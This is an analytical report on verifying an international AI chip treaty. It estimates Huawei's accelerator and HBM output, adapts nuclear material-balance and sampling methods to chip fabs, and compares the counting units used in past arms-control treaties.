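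Epoch AI estimated how many stacks Huawei had left at the start of 2026. It assumed that Huawei had received 80 percent of the stacks, or 10.4 million. In late 2024 and 2025, Huawei produced about 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight. Those chips contained 6.1 million stacks, so with a packaging yield of 80 percent Huawei would have used 7.6 million. The remaining 2.8 million were enough for 280,000 more 910Cs at the same yield.

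Because that result is a small difference between two large numbers, it is very sensitive to the assumptions. The remainder would be enough for 150,000 910Cs if Huawei received 70 percent of the stacks instead of 80, and for 410,000 if it received 90 percent. Epoch AI then adds 150,000 chips, assuming that smuggled memory replaced some of the stock in 2025, which brings its estimate for 2026 to 430,000. It infers the smuggling from unusually high revenue at two distributors and calls the result highly speculative.

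SemiAnalysis expected Huawei's output to collapse once the foreign stacks ran out. It forecast that CXMT would make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, while the available logic dies would suffice for more than 5 million. A forecast of Huawei's capacity could be 300,000 or more than 5 million, depending on whether the forecaster counted memory or logic.

That may explain an otherwise puzzling estimate. The letter from the House Select Committee on China cites a report that US officials, when they decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, considered estimates that Huawei's capacity for the 910C would reach "a few million" in 2026. Neither Huawei's reported plan nor Epoch AI's estimate comes close to that many 910Cs, but the figure is reasonable as an estimate of logic capacity. If the officials took it for the number of accelerators Huawei could ship,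 they overestimated that number several times over.

### The figures for 2026

According to Gulf News, Huawei planned to produce up to 1.6 million dies in 2026. Epoch AI estimates 1.5 million units. The two numbers are close, but they measure different things.

The plan was for 600,000 910Cs with two dies each and 100,000 of a new chip with four dies each. That is 1.6 million dies but only 700,000 accelerators. Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million is for accelerators, each with two computing dies.

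| Unit | Reported plan for 2026 | Epoch AI's estimate | Estimate ÷ plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 700,000 | 1.5 million | 2.1 |
| Logic dies | 1.6 million | 3 million | 1.9 |
| H100-equivalents | 525,000–630,000 | 880,000 | 1.4–1.7 |
| HBM stacks | 5.2–6.4 million | 4.7 million | 0.7–0.9 |

The plan's figures are ranges because it is unclear what the four-die chip was. It may have been equivalent to two 910Cs, with 16 stacks, or it may have been the 950DT, a four-stack chip that Huawei had announced for the same time of year. If it was the 950DT, two of the four dies were probably input-output dies, and the plan included only 1.4 million computing dies.

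Epoch AI's estimate has about twice as many accelerators as the plan but fewer HBM stacks, because half of its accelerators are 950PRs, which are not among the plan's two types of chip and probably have no HBM. Without the 950PRs, Epoch AI's estimate is 750,000 accelerators, 7 percent more than the plan's 700,000.

Patel and colleagues considered this option in September 2025 but judged slower memory unsuitable for the leading language models. They concluded that without more foreign HBM, Huawei could not make even 1 million Ascend chips in 2026. Epoch AI's total is 50% higher than that, although it assumes very little new foreign memory. The smuggled HBM in its 2026 estimate is enough for only 80,000 950DTs.

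The 750,000 figure for the 950PR is a production target that Tom's Hardware reported, not a count of chips produced. Epoch AI notes that its total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million units in 2026. If both numbers come from Huawei's own targets, the match does little to confirm the total.

The two forecasts give similar numbers of chips with Chinese HBM but different numbers of HBM stacks. SemiAnalysis expected 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, which have eight stacks each, and Epoch AI expects 240,000 950DTs, which have four. Epoch AI's chips contain 960,000 stacks, less than half of the 2 million that SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to make. Part of the difference is that Epoch AI counts only Huawei's share of CXMT's output and SemiAnalysis counts all of it. The rest is a disagreement about how quickly CXMT can expand.

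Even Epoch AI's lower figure may be too high. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported on 25 November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, while Huawei was shipping HBM under its own name without saying who made it. The 240,000 950DTs may therefore include stockpiled or smuggled HBM, or Huawei may have made fewer than that. An outsider could settle the question by opening a few of the chips.

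## Checking the declared figures against records and each other

Nuclear inspectors have spent decades checking declared quantities, and their basic method resembles stocktaking in a warehouse. The plant counts what it has on a set day, records everything that arrives and leaves, and counts again at the end of the period. The balance difference is

opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

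If a warehouse starts with 500 crates, receives 300, ships 250 and ends with 540, 10 crates are missing. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) calls this quantity "material unaccounted for" in its safeguards glossary.

What inspectors can conclude from a difference depends on what the plant handles. They can count items such as fuel assemblies, so any difference needs an explanation. Plants have to measure powders and liquids, and every measurement has some error. The IAEA expects a standard error of 0.2 percent when a uranium enrichment plant closes its balance, 1 percent for plutonium reprocessing, 4 percent for separate scrap stores and 25 percent for waste stores.

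At a plant that processes 1,000 kg of plutonium a year, a standard error of 1 percent is 10 kg. Inspectors typically treat a difference as significant only if it exceeds two or three times the standard error, or 20 to 30 kg. Somebody could therefore take 8 kg, roughly enough for a bomb, without falsifying any records, and inspectors checking the balance would probably not notice.

Chip inspectors have an advantage because wafers, dies, HBM stacks and packages are all items that can be counted. But chip plants scrap a large share of what they make. Nuclear inspectors call unverified entries such as discards and transfers to waste "MUF tuners" (MUF stands for material unaccounted for), because an operator can adjust them until the accounts balance. A chip plant could adjust its scrap entries in the same way.

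### Linking the balances

Each plant needs a separate balance for each kind of part, and one plant's shipments should match the next plant's receipts. The IAEA matches nuclear shipments with receipts and sends states the results twice a year. A nuclear plant may measure 95 kg in a drum labelled 100 kg because two scales give different readings. Dies can be counted, so if a packaging plant receives 95,000 from a shipment of 100,000, somebody has lost or taken the other 5,000.

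The balances are more useful when inspectors compare them with one another. Suppose a packaging plant makes accelerators that each contain one logic die, five HBM stacks and one substrate. It declares that it assembled 400,000 packages this month, including failed ones.

| | Logic dies | HBM stacks | Substrates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 200,000 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Receipts | 420,000 | 2,150,000 | 430,000 |
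| Used in declared packages | 400,000 | 2,000,000 | 400,000 |
| Closing stock | 220,000 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Balance difference | 0 | 150,000 | 30,000 |

The declared logic dies are all accounted for, but the missing stacks and substrates are exactly enough for another 30,000 accelerators. Failed packages can't explain this, because each would also contain a logic die. The plant could say that it damaged the parts before assembly, but then it should be able to show them to inspectors. If it can't, the most likely explanation is that it assembled 30,000 packages with undeclared dies.

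Time lags can produce similar gaps without cheating. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* assumes a fab finishes a logic wafer about 10 weeks (range 8 to 14) before the accelerator ships, and the HBM and interposer enter packaging about 8 weeks before shipment.

Suppose a designer ships 300,000 one-die accelerators in the first quarter and 400,000 in the second, at an even rate within each quarter. With a 10-week lag and 13 weeks in a quarter, the number of good dies the fab finishes for them in the first quarter is

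3/13 × 300,000 + 10/13 × 400,000 ≈ 377,000.

That is 77,000 more dies than accelerators shipped, only because production is growing. If the true lag were 8 weeks, the fab would finish about 362,000 dies, and an analyst who assumed 10 weeks would think 15,000 were missing.

Inspectors don't need to assume a lag if they can count the unfinished goods at every plant on the same day. This is a big job, because for a fab that produces 420,000 good dies a month, about 970,000 are somewhere between the finished wafer and the shipped accelerator. Inspectors could reduce the work by sealing boxes of stored wafers and trays of dies. The IAEA uses electronic seals that log every opening, so its inspectors don't have to measure sealed material again at each visit.

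### How a false yield hides good dies

The balance has a more serious weakness at the wafer test. Suppose a fab starts and finishes 10,000 wafers a month, with 60 dies on each, and declares a yield of 70 percent when the true yield is 75 percent.

| | Declared | True |
|---|---|---|
| Good dies | 420,000 | 450,000 |
| Rejects | 180,000 | 150,000 |
| Total | 600,000 | 600,000 |

Both columns add up to 600,000, so the balance difference is zero. But 30,000 good dies a month, or 360,000 a year, go unrecorded. If these dies are like the H100's and 98 percent of packages work, they are enough for about 353,000 H100-equivalents a year, two-fifths of Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's total output in 2026. Both yields are well within the range outsiders consider normal.

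To support the false figure, the fab must show inspectors 180,000 rejects. If it has already removed the 30,000 good dies, it has only 150,000. Inspectors could count the rejects and then watch the fab crush them, so that it can't keep some and present them again the next month.

The fab could make up the shortfall with rejects from undeclared wafers. But at a yield of 75 percent each wafer supplies only 15 rejects, so it would need 2,000 extra wafers a month, a fifth of its declared starts. Blank pieces of silicon would be cheaper, but an inspector with a microscope could recognise them.

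Inspectors should count the rejects before the plant breaks them, because broken dies have to be weighed instead. The 180,000 rejects weigh about 265 kg at full wafer thickness. If weighing them had the 4 percent error that the IAEA expects for nuclear scrap, the standard error would be about 7,200 dies. Inspectors would probably notice 30,000 missing dies, but not 10,000.

Alternatively, the fab could leave the good dies among the rejects and collect them later. The count would then be correct, so inspectors would have to retest a sample of the rejects to find the good dies.

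Deliveries of other parts provide a check that does not depend on the fab. The packaging plant in the earlier table was missing 150,000 stacks and 30,000 substrates, which is what 30,000 hidden dies would use. A state could avoid that discrepancy by buying the parts secretly or by storing the bare dies until it left the treaty. If it stored the dies, only the checks on rejects would work.

Inspectors should also track the declared yield over time, as the IAEA does with balance differences. If a fab's declared yield for AI dies stays at 70 percent for two years while its yield for phone processors keeps improving, inspectors have a reason to test more rejects. The gap would not prove cheating, since a new design can lower the yield.

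### How many items to test

The IAEA's basic formula for the size of a sample is

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up.

N is the number of items, D is the number of false ones inspectors want to be able to detect, and β is the acceptable chance of missing all of them. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, describe the formula as an approximation to the exact probability of selecting at least one defective item.

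For the reject bin, N is 180,000 and D is 30,000. For a 5 percent chance of missing every good die, the approximate formula gives 18 tests and the exact calculation gives 17.

Detecting smaller violations requires much larger samples. The IAEA commonly aims for a detection probability of 20, 50 or 90 percent. For 100,000 items, reaching those probabilities requires the following sample sizes.

| False items among 100,000 | 20% chance of detection | 50% | 90% |
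|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23 | 70 | 230 |
| 100 | 223 | 691 | 2,277 |
| 10 | 2,207 | 6,697 | 20,568 |

The number of tests needed depends far more on the share of false items than on the total number of items. If 1 percent of items are false, a 90 percent chance of finding at least one takes 230 tests for 100,000 items and 231 for a million.

The IAEA sets D by dividing the amount of material it wants to detect by the amount in each item. An AI treaty could do the same with computing power. If the parties want to detect the diversion of 10,000 H100-equivalents, D is 10,000 for H100s but 4,406 for B300s, each of which equals 2.27 H100s. Inspectors would therefore need larger samples for faster chips. For a 90 percent chance of detection among 100,000 chips, they would have to test 24 H100s or 53 B300s.

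The formula assumes that the test always detects a false item. If it detects only half of them, inspectors need about twice as many tests. They must also choose the items themselves, at random, from the whole population.

Sampling from a state's own list can't reveal accelerators that the state left off it. To detect those, inspectors have to check the serial numbers of the accelerators they find against the list, which works only in places they are allowed to enter.

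### Epoch AI's reconstruction of 2024 and 2025

Epoch AI has used public information to attempt something close to a material balance for AI chips. This is probably the best available test of how well cross-checking works, although Epoch AI did it to find out how much of the world's chipmaking supply AI uses rather than to detect cheating.

Epoch AI estimates, mostly from revenue, how many chips the four leading US designers sold each quarter. It dates production earlier to account for time lags and adds chips that the designers made but did not sell. It then converts the chips into logic wafers, CoWoS wafers and HBM, allowing for yields.

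It subtracts these amounts from its estimates of total supply, which it bases on company revenue and trade reports, and calls the remainder "Other". This remainder is like a balance difference, except that it also includes other companies' legitimate use and idle capacity.

| Quantity | Epoch AI | Outside estimate |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC's 3 nm wafers, 2025 | 1.28 million | 1.19 million (SemiAnalysis) |
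| Nvidia's CoWoS wafers, 2024 | 187,000 | 192,000 (JP Morgan) |
| AMD's CoWoS wafers, 2025 | 55,000 | 52,000 (JP Morgan) |
| Google's CoWoS wafers, 2025 | 81,000 | 80,000 (Global Semi Research) |
| Google's CoWoS wafers, 2024 | 51,000 | 70,000 (JP Morgan) |
| Nvidia's share of HBM by value, 2025 | 69% | 68% (TrendForce) |
| AMD's share of HBM by value, 2025 | 7% | 10% (TrendForce) |

Most of the estimates agree to within 10 percent. The largest gap in wafers is for Google in 2024, where JP Morgan's figure is 37 percent higher. That figure covers all the wafers of Broadcom, Google's design partner, and may include chips for other customers. JP Morgan does not publish its method, so Epoch AI can't explain the difference.

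Some of the agreement may also come from shared sources. Epoch AI took its CoWoS capacity figures partly from the trade site SemiWiki, then compared AMD's and Google's shares of that capacity with SemiWiki's estimates.

The check on Nvidia's H20 is more convincing. When the US government restricted exports of the chip in April 2025, Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of stock. Epoch AI had estimated the cost of making each H20 by adding up the costs of its parts. Dividing the write-down by that estimate gave 600,000 to 700,000 chips, and independent reports of the number of chips affected by the restrictions gave the same range. This supports Epoch AI's method for converting dollar figures into chip counts, at least for the H20, but it does not test the estimate of Nvidia's total output.

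The write-down also shows why inspectors need stock records as well as sales records. Reuters reported that Nvidia had another 700,000 chips, all H200s, in stock at the end of 2025. An analyst who counted only sales would have missed both these and the written-down chips, about 1.3 million in all.

The HBM remainder is the best hint that this kind of accounting can reveal hidden activity. Epoch AI could not assign 36 percent of the world's HBM supply in the last quarter of 2024, worth about $2.65 billion, to the four designers. This fits the reported Chinese stockpiling before US export controls took effect. At Epoch AI's prices, the 7 million stacks that Samsung reportedly sent to China that December were worth $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion, about half to two-thirds of the unassigned amount.

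The 36 percent is weaker evidence than it seems, though. By Epoch AI's figures, the four designers used 64 to 68 percent of HBM throughout 2024, so the unassigned share was always about a third. Only its value changed at the end of the year, rising by roughly $1 billion because the whole market grew. In the first quarter of 2025, with the controls in force, the unassigned share fell to 15 percent, or about $940 million. This fall is stronger evidence. An analyst who didn't know about the stockpiling could have seen that something had changed, but not who had bought the memory.

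The method is also far too coarse to detect the false yield in the earlier example. Epoch AI's price range of $17,000 to $22,000 per 3 nm wafer implies that TSMC finished between 364,000 and 471,000 such wafers in the last quarter of 2025. The 360,000 dies hidden in a year would come from only about 8,000 wafers. The HBM for those dies, at 80 GB per accelerator and $15 per gigabyte, would be worth about $430 million, or 1.2 percent of the HBM supply in 2025.

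Epoch AI warns that its quarterly figures depend heavily on the assumed lags. For the first quarter of 2025, the four designers used more CoWoS capacity than existed in a meaningful share of its simulations. Epoch AI also must guess which parts of Nvidia's inventory belong to AI chips, and it has no inventory figures for Google or Amazon. More fundamentally, the method relies on the published accounts of listed companies, which a government chip programme would not provide. An inspector with access to records could replace most of the estimates with counts and would not need prices.

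### Inspectors at the gate

Inspectors can also count products as they leave a plant. The main precedent is the INF Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union banned their ground-launched missiles of shorter and intermediate range. According to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter in a history of the American inspections, each side could keep up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's plants, around the clock, for up to 13 years. They could watch the gates and patrol the perimeter but not go inside.

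The Americans went to Votkinsk because the plant there had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and still made the permitted SS-25. The two had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters and railcars. The clearest difference was the second stage, which was 2.87 metres long in the SS-20 and 3.07 metres in the SS-25.

Inspectors weighed and measured every railcar large and heavy enough to hold a banned missile, and used an X-ray scanner to measure the missile in its canister. Eight times a year, they could also choose a canister and have it opened. The openings alone would have been a weak check, because if one missile in 100 had been an SS-20, eight openings would have had an 8 percent chance of finding it. The openings and the scanner together made cheating much riskier.

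The scanner also caused a dispute because the Soviets worried that its X-rays might affect the missile's solid fuel and reveal details of the missile's design, according to the Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile*. The two sides settled it by changing how the Americans operated the machine, while keeping the measurements the treaty required. They later extended gate monitoring to START, as DTRA's *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)* explains.

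A chip plant would be harder to monitor in this way. At Votkinsk, inspectors could ignore anything too small to hold a missile. The 30,000 dies hidden in a month would fill about 19 litres, so an employee could carry them out in a suitcase.

Gate monitoring would work better at the fab, if the silicon leaves it as whole wafers. At 45 good dies per wafer, diverting 30,000 good dies would mean removing 667 wafers, or 27 boxes. Inspectors could count the boxes and open a few at random. But these checks would not reveal a false yield, because the hidden dies would leave on declared wafers. The treaty would also need monitoring at the plant that cuts the wafers, with searches of people and waste as well as shipments. That would be more intrusive than anything the inspectors did at Votkinsk.

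### Limiting what inspectors learn

Fab operators would object to giving a rival's inspectors their yields, customer lists or processing steps. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes the general problem as a trade-off between transparency and security, which disappears if a check reveals only whether a state is complying. Past inspections often revealed more. Saddam Hussein, for example, obstructed UN inspectors partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what the inspectors learned about his security services against him.

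Inspectors could start by checking a random sample of the fab's records. Each day, the fab could send them a cryptographic hash of the records for every finished lot. A hash is a short string that changes if anyone alters the file. If the fab adds a random number to the file before hashing it, the hash reveals practically nothing about the contents. A fab that finishes 10,000 wafers a month has about 400 lots of 25 wafers. If 40 of those lots had false records, inspectors who opened the records for 23 lots at random would have about a 90 percent chance of selecting at least one false record. Inspectors could use the hashes to confirm that nobody had changed the records since the fab sent the hashes, but they would still need physical checks to establish whether the records were true.

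This would not keep the yield secret, because 23 lots contain 575 wafers, more than enough to estimate it. A computer could check the records instead and report only whether the balances close. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a similar arrangement for AI models, called confidential computing. Both sides review the program and supply private data, but they learn only the final result. The board warns that current hardware is probably not secure against everything a state could do. For yield data, a neutral team of inspectors bound to secrecy may be more practical for now.

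Governments have accepted similar intrusions before. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that nearly all states disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities were, and that the United States and the Soviet Union even disclosed the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. Companies have less reason than governments to accept such intrusions, so states would probably have to compensate fabs or legally require them to cooperate.

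### What researchers expect from fab inspections

Researchers who study AI verification generally regard fabs as a good place to inspect. Harack and colleagues call semiconductor fabrication a key choke point. Scher and Thiergart propose using inspectors and cameras at fabs to confirm declared capacity, look for unauthorised production and check that chips have any features the treaty requires. Wasil and colleagues suggest examining chips partway through production.

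Scher and Thiergart also recommend interviews and protection for whistleblowers. These could be especially useful against a falsely declared yield, because engineers need the true figure to run the fab. A state that lied about yield would have to keep two sets of data and trust everyone who saw the real one.

The proposals are more convincing on whether a fab exists and what equipment it has than on how many chips it makes. The limits that Wasil and colleagues would derive from floor area or the number of lithography machines would not reveal a falsely low yield, since the hidden dies come from declared wafers processed on declared machines. To detect the false figure, inspectors would have to examine the rejected dies and the deliveries of other parts.

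A material balance also covers only the plants a state declares. Wasil and colleagues list concealed manufacturing capacity as the way to evade fab inspections, and Harack and colleagues warn that secret production would make an account of known chips misleading. However, a secret fab would need scarce equipment and skilled staff. Scher and Thiergart think that tracking critical parts of the supply chain, such as extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, could probably prevent covert production for years.

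Baker's review of nuclear inspections found that the strongest system for each type of nuclear treaty has had no known major failure, though these systems have faced at most a few known attempts at serious violations. An earlier system that focused on declared nuclear facilities repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections.

The ratings below assume that inspectors can enter declared plants, choose their own samples and see the records they need.

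| Unit | Records | Direct observation | Ease of falsification | Secrecy cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer starts per month | Good: lot records, scanner logs, invoices for blank wafers | Good for the total, fair for the AI share | Hard for the total, easier for the product mix | Medium: products and processing steps |
| Good dies | Detailed, but mostly the maker's own | Poor without retests | Easy if nobody checks the rejects | High: yield and production cost |
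| HBM stacks | Good: few makers and few large buyers | Good: X-rays show the stacks in a package | Moderate: hidden stocks and reused stacks | Medium: memory yields and customers |
| Packaged accelerators | Very good: serial numbers, test logs, substrate invoices, deliveries | Very good: inspectors can count them at the plant and in data centres | Hard if inspectors can also visit data centres | Low to medium: sales volumes and customers |
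| Total FLOP/s | As good as the package count, plus a rating for each model | Fair: laboratories can test samples | Moderate: firmware can hide a chip's full speed | Low for chips on sale, high for secret designs |

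## How earlier treaties chose their units

Arms control treaties have often limited something easier to check than the danger the parties feared. Naval powers worried about one another's fighting strength, for example, agreed to limit the weight of their ships. Someone then had to decide how much of the danger each counted unit represented, and governments adjusted their forces to suit that rule.

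### Tons of warship

In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to stop racing to build battleships. A ship's strength depends on its guns, armour, speed and range, and the five powers had no formula that combined them, so they mostly limited weight. The treaty text in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), from *Foreign Relations of the United States*, limited replacement battleships to a total of 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches.

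A ship gets lighter as it burns fuel, so the parties needed a standard condition for measuring its weight. According to Naval Gazing's *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018), an article on an enthusiast's site, the obvious choice was to include some fraction of the fuel, but the Americans objected because their ships had to cross the Pacific and needed more fuel than, say, Italian ones. The parties compromised on "standard displacement", the weight of a ship with its crew, weapons, ammunition and provisions aboard but no fuel or reserve boiler water, although no ship ever sailed in that condition.

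The Pensacola, the first American cruiser built to the treaty's limits, had a standard displacement of 9,100 tons and a full displacement of 11,512 tons, so the exclusion kept 2,412 tons from counting. If that weight had counted, a navy that needed long range would have had to give up a similar weight of guns or armour. Choosing an 8-bit or 4-bit rating for accelerators would favour one side in the same way.

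The treaty allowed cruisers of up to 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns. Because Britain wanted about 70 cruisers, the conference dropped any limit on their total number or tonnage. According to Naval Gazing, the maximum allowed size quickly became standard.

The United States also interpreted the treaty loosely. It converted two unfinished battlecruisers, Lexington and Saratoga, into aircraft carriers. The treaty allowed 33,000 tons for each conversion, but each ship displaced 36,000. The United States argued that a separate allowance of 3,000 tons, for protecting existing ships against air and submarine attack, also applied to the conversions. That allowance does mention aircraft carriers, but it covers the reconstruction of "retained" ships, and these two were still being built.

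Japan broke the limit, most flagrantly with its Mogami class of cruisers. The treaty had no inspectors. Each navy reported the displacement of its new battleships and carriers, along with their length, beam and draft (the depth of the hull below the waterline), from which the other navies could estimate the weight. But draft is easy to misreport. On a hull the size of the Pensacola's, 570 by 65 feet, one foot of draft adds about 740 tons of displacement if the waterline area fills 70 percent of that rectangle. In a comment below the article, its author guesses that a navy could hide an excess of perhaps 30 percent.

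The London treaty of 1930 (the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*) kept the definition for surface ships but gave submarines their own version, which also left out lubricating oil, fresh water and ballast water.

### Tonnes a chemical plant could make

The Chemical Weapons Convention measures a plant's capacity by how much of a specific chemical it can make with the process it uses or plans to use, so no conversion is needed. Capacity means the plant's "nameplate" figure, which is the output demonstrated in one or more test runs under conditions set for maximum quantity. If there is no nameplate figure, the treaty uses the plant's calculated design output.

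This definition prevents a state from declaring a low capacity because orders were slack. A fab could apply it without a special test by using its output in the busiest month in its lot records. A fab that had never run at full capacity would have to calculate its capacity from its machines.

Applying the rule to "a specific chip" is difficult because a fab's capacity depends on which chip it makes. The illustrative fab with ten scanners could make 38,300 wafers a month of one chip or 30,700 of another, but not both at once. Adding the two figures would count the same machines twice, so the parties would have to agree on one reference chip for each fab.

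The larger difference is that an accelerator can double in speed and still be one accelerator, whereas a tonne of a given chemical is the same from any plant in any year. The convention's definition therefore gives nobody a reason to redesign the chemical.

### Warheads per missile and per bomber

In the 1991 START I treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to limit nuclear warheads, but satellites can't detect how many a missile carries. The treaty therefore assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads. The Federation of American Scientists' *START* (1992) lists 3 for the American Minuteman III, 8 for the Trident II, 10 for the Soviet SS-18 and 1 for the SS-25. Each side multiplied its deployed missiles by these numbers, added an allowance for bombers, and had to keep the total within 6,000.

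The treaty also had to stop a state from introducing a new missile with an artificially low warhead count. The text in the US State Department's *START Treaty* assigns a new type the highest number of warheads it has carried in a flight test. If the missile made the movements for releasing a warhead during a test, that counted as a warhead even if none was released.

Many new missile types also had a minimum warhead count based on throw-weight, which is roughly the payload a missile can carry. The parties took 40 percent of the throw-weight, divided it by the weight of the lightest warhead tested on the missile, and rounded down. With a throw-weight of 2,000 kg and a lightest warhead of 150 kg, the result is 800 ÷ 150 = 5.3, so the missile counted as at least 5 warheads even if its owner had tested it with only 3.

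A state could lower the number for some existing types, within limits. If it took off more than two warheads per missile, it had to destroy the platform that held them and install a new one. For the Minuteman III, it had to do this for any reduction. These rules made it slow and expensive to put the warheads back.

START I's fixed warhead numbers were easy to check, but they became inaccurate. Pifer's *New START* (2010) reports that in July 2009 the treaty attributed more than 5,900 warheads to the United States, which deployed about 2,200. The United States had removed far more warheads than the counting rule recognised. Russia was attributed almost 3,900 warheads and deployed an estimated 2,600 to 2,700.

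New START, signed in 2010, counted the warheads actually on each missile, and inspectors could check up to ten times a year. But it counted every heavy bomber as one warhead, although each could carry between 6 and 20 weapons (Kristensen 2010). Kristensen estimates that this rule would have left about 450 American and 860 Russian warheads uncounted in the forces of the time. Because the treaty had no separate limit on missile warheads, either side could use the room this created to put more warheads on its missiles.

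Accounts differ on why New START counted each bomber as one warhead. Kristensen cites US officials who wanted to count actual weapons but said Russia refused inspections of the storage bunkers at bomber bases. Pifer explains that neither side normally kept weapons aboard its bombers, so there was no actual load to count. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2010), a specialist blog, objects that the parties could have assigned ten warheads per bomber without any inspection. That seems right, since secrecy can explain why the parties used a fixed number but not why they chose such a low one. START I had assigned ten warheads to most American bombers with long-range cruise missiles and eight to most Soviet ones.

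Counting real bomber weapons had not worked well either. Under the Moscow Treaty of 2002, the United States counted weapons loaded on bombers or stored at their bases. Kristensen reports that it then moved large numbers of bombs and cruise missiles to central storage, which took them out of the count without destroying any. A treaty that counted only accelerators installed in data centres would likewise encourage states to keep others in warehouses.

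In February 2021 the United States and Russia extended New START by five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty*. That was the longest extension the treaty allowed, and it ended in February 2026.

### Centrifuges and separative work

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is the closest parallel to a limit on chips. The other parties worried about how fast Iran could enrich uranium, which engineers measure in separative work units (SWU). The calculation is

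separative work = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f), with V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x ÷ (1 − x)).

P, W and F are the kilograms of product, waste and feed, and p, w and f are the fractions of uranium-235 in each. Separative work, like total FLOP/s, is a calculated quantity that nobody can observe directly in a factory.

The main text of the Iran nuclear deal, reproduced in USIP's *The Final Deal*, expresses Iran's "enrichment capacity" at its Natanz site as a number of centrifuges, 5,060 of the oldest type (the IR-1). Iran had to cut its installed centrifuges by about two-thirds to 6,104, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Longevity of Major Iran Nuclear Agreement Provisions* (2015), and could enrich uranium with only those 5,060.

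*Procedure to determine the SWU attribution to the IR-1, IR-2m and IR-4* (2016), published by the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service, sets an IR-1's output at 1.0 SWU a year, based on experience. The limit was therefore 5,060 SWU a year. Making 1 kg of uranium at the deal's maximum enrichment of 3.67 percent takes about 4.7 SWU if the waste contains 0.3 percent uranium-235, so Iran could make about 1,090 kg a year.

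If Iran had replaced each IR-1 with a machine five times as productive, the count would have stayed at 5,060 while capacity rose to 25,300 SWU. The EEAS's *Annex I* prevents this by restricting the machines themselves. Iran could replace a broken IR-1 only with another IR-1, had to keep the agreed arrangement of machines, and could build or test only the types named in the deal. Inspectors could also number and count every rotor tube, the spinning part of a centrifuge, for 20 years.

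A limit on the machines a state may operate does not stop it from preparing better ones. The restrictions on newer types were due to loosen at the end of year 8, when Iran could start building up to 200 IR-6 and 200 IR-8 machines a year, at first without rotors. Iran could then have had up to 400 of each by the end of year 10. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, called this a "surge capacity" that would be ready as soon as the first phase ended.

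For years 11 to 13, the parties planned to measure the output of two newer types of centrifuge. The IAEA would randomly choose a cascade, a group of connected centrifuges. Iran would run it steadily for nine hours and then collect the product and waste for three more. Both sides would weigh the material, and each would analyse half the samples. The official figure would be the average of two such runs.

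Iran specified the normal speed and gas flow, so it could have chosen settings that made the machines look worse than they were. The inspectors would also have tested the cascade at 15 percent above and below the declared flow, but those results would not have counted toward the average. A chipmaker could similarly understate its chips' performance if it chose the clock speed for a test. The United States left the deal in 2018, years before any of these measurements were due.

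### What a limit would reward in chips

Chip designers would have similar reasons to adapt. The table shows what each of the five units would encourage if a treaty limited only that unit.

| Unit limited | Design change it rewards | Example under an unchanged limit |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer starts per month | Denser processes, smaller dies | TSMC's N3P fits about twice as many transistors into the same area as SMIC's best process in mass production |
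| Good dies | Larger dies | An 800 mm² die has four times the silicon of a 200 mm² die |
| HBM stacks | Taller stacks, accelerators without HBM | A 16-layer HBM4 stack holds a third more than a 12-layer one |
| Packaged accelerators | Larger packages | The package TSMC plans for 2028 holds about five times as many computing dies as a Rubin |
| Total FLOP/s | Understated ratings, more memory bandwidth per operation | H20s with the same total rating as one H100 have eight times its memory bandwidth |

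These are predictions, since no such limits exist, but chip designers have already responded to export thresholds. Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just below one of them, much as navies built cruisers to the treaty limit of 10,000 tons.

Some of the changes would use many more wafers. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, a million good dies the size of an H100's take about 37,000 wafers, while a million good 200 mm² dies take about 4,200. A designer who switched to the larger dies would get four times the silicon from nine times the wafers, which makes sense only if the limit on dies is much tighter than the supply of wafers.

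The industry is moving towards taller stacks, larger packages and denser processes anyway, so treaty partners would find it hard to distinguish evasion from ordinary progress.

Some treaties reduced this problem by limiting two things at once. The Washington treaty limited guns as well as tonnage, and START I limited total throw-weight as well as warheads. Scher and colleagues also use two measures, though for groups of chips in data centres and not for production. They would monitor any group with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing or 1,280 GB of memory. Under the computing threshold alone, a group of up to 31 Huawei Ascend 950DTs would go unmonitored, but the memory threshold reduces that to 8 for the 144 GB version.

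### Fixed values for accelerators

A chip treaty could follow START I and list a fixed value for each accelerator model. Measured by 8-bit arithmetic, the H100 would count as 1, the B300 as 2.27 and the Ascend 950 as 0.51. The draft by Scher and colleagues shows why a general definition is not enough. It defines an H100-equivalent as either 989 TFLOPS on 16-bit numbers or a TPP of 15,824. Both definitions give an H100 a value of 1, but a B300 counts as 2.3 under the first and 3.4 under the second.

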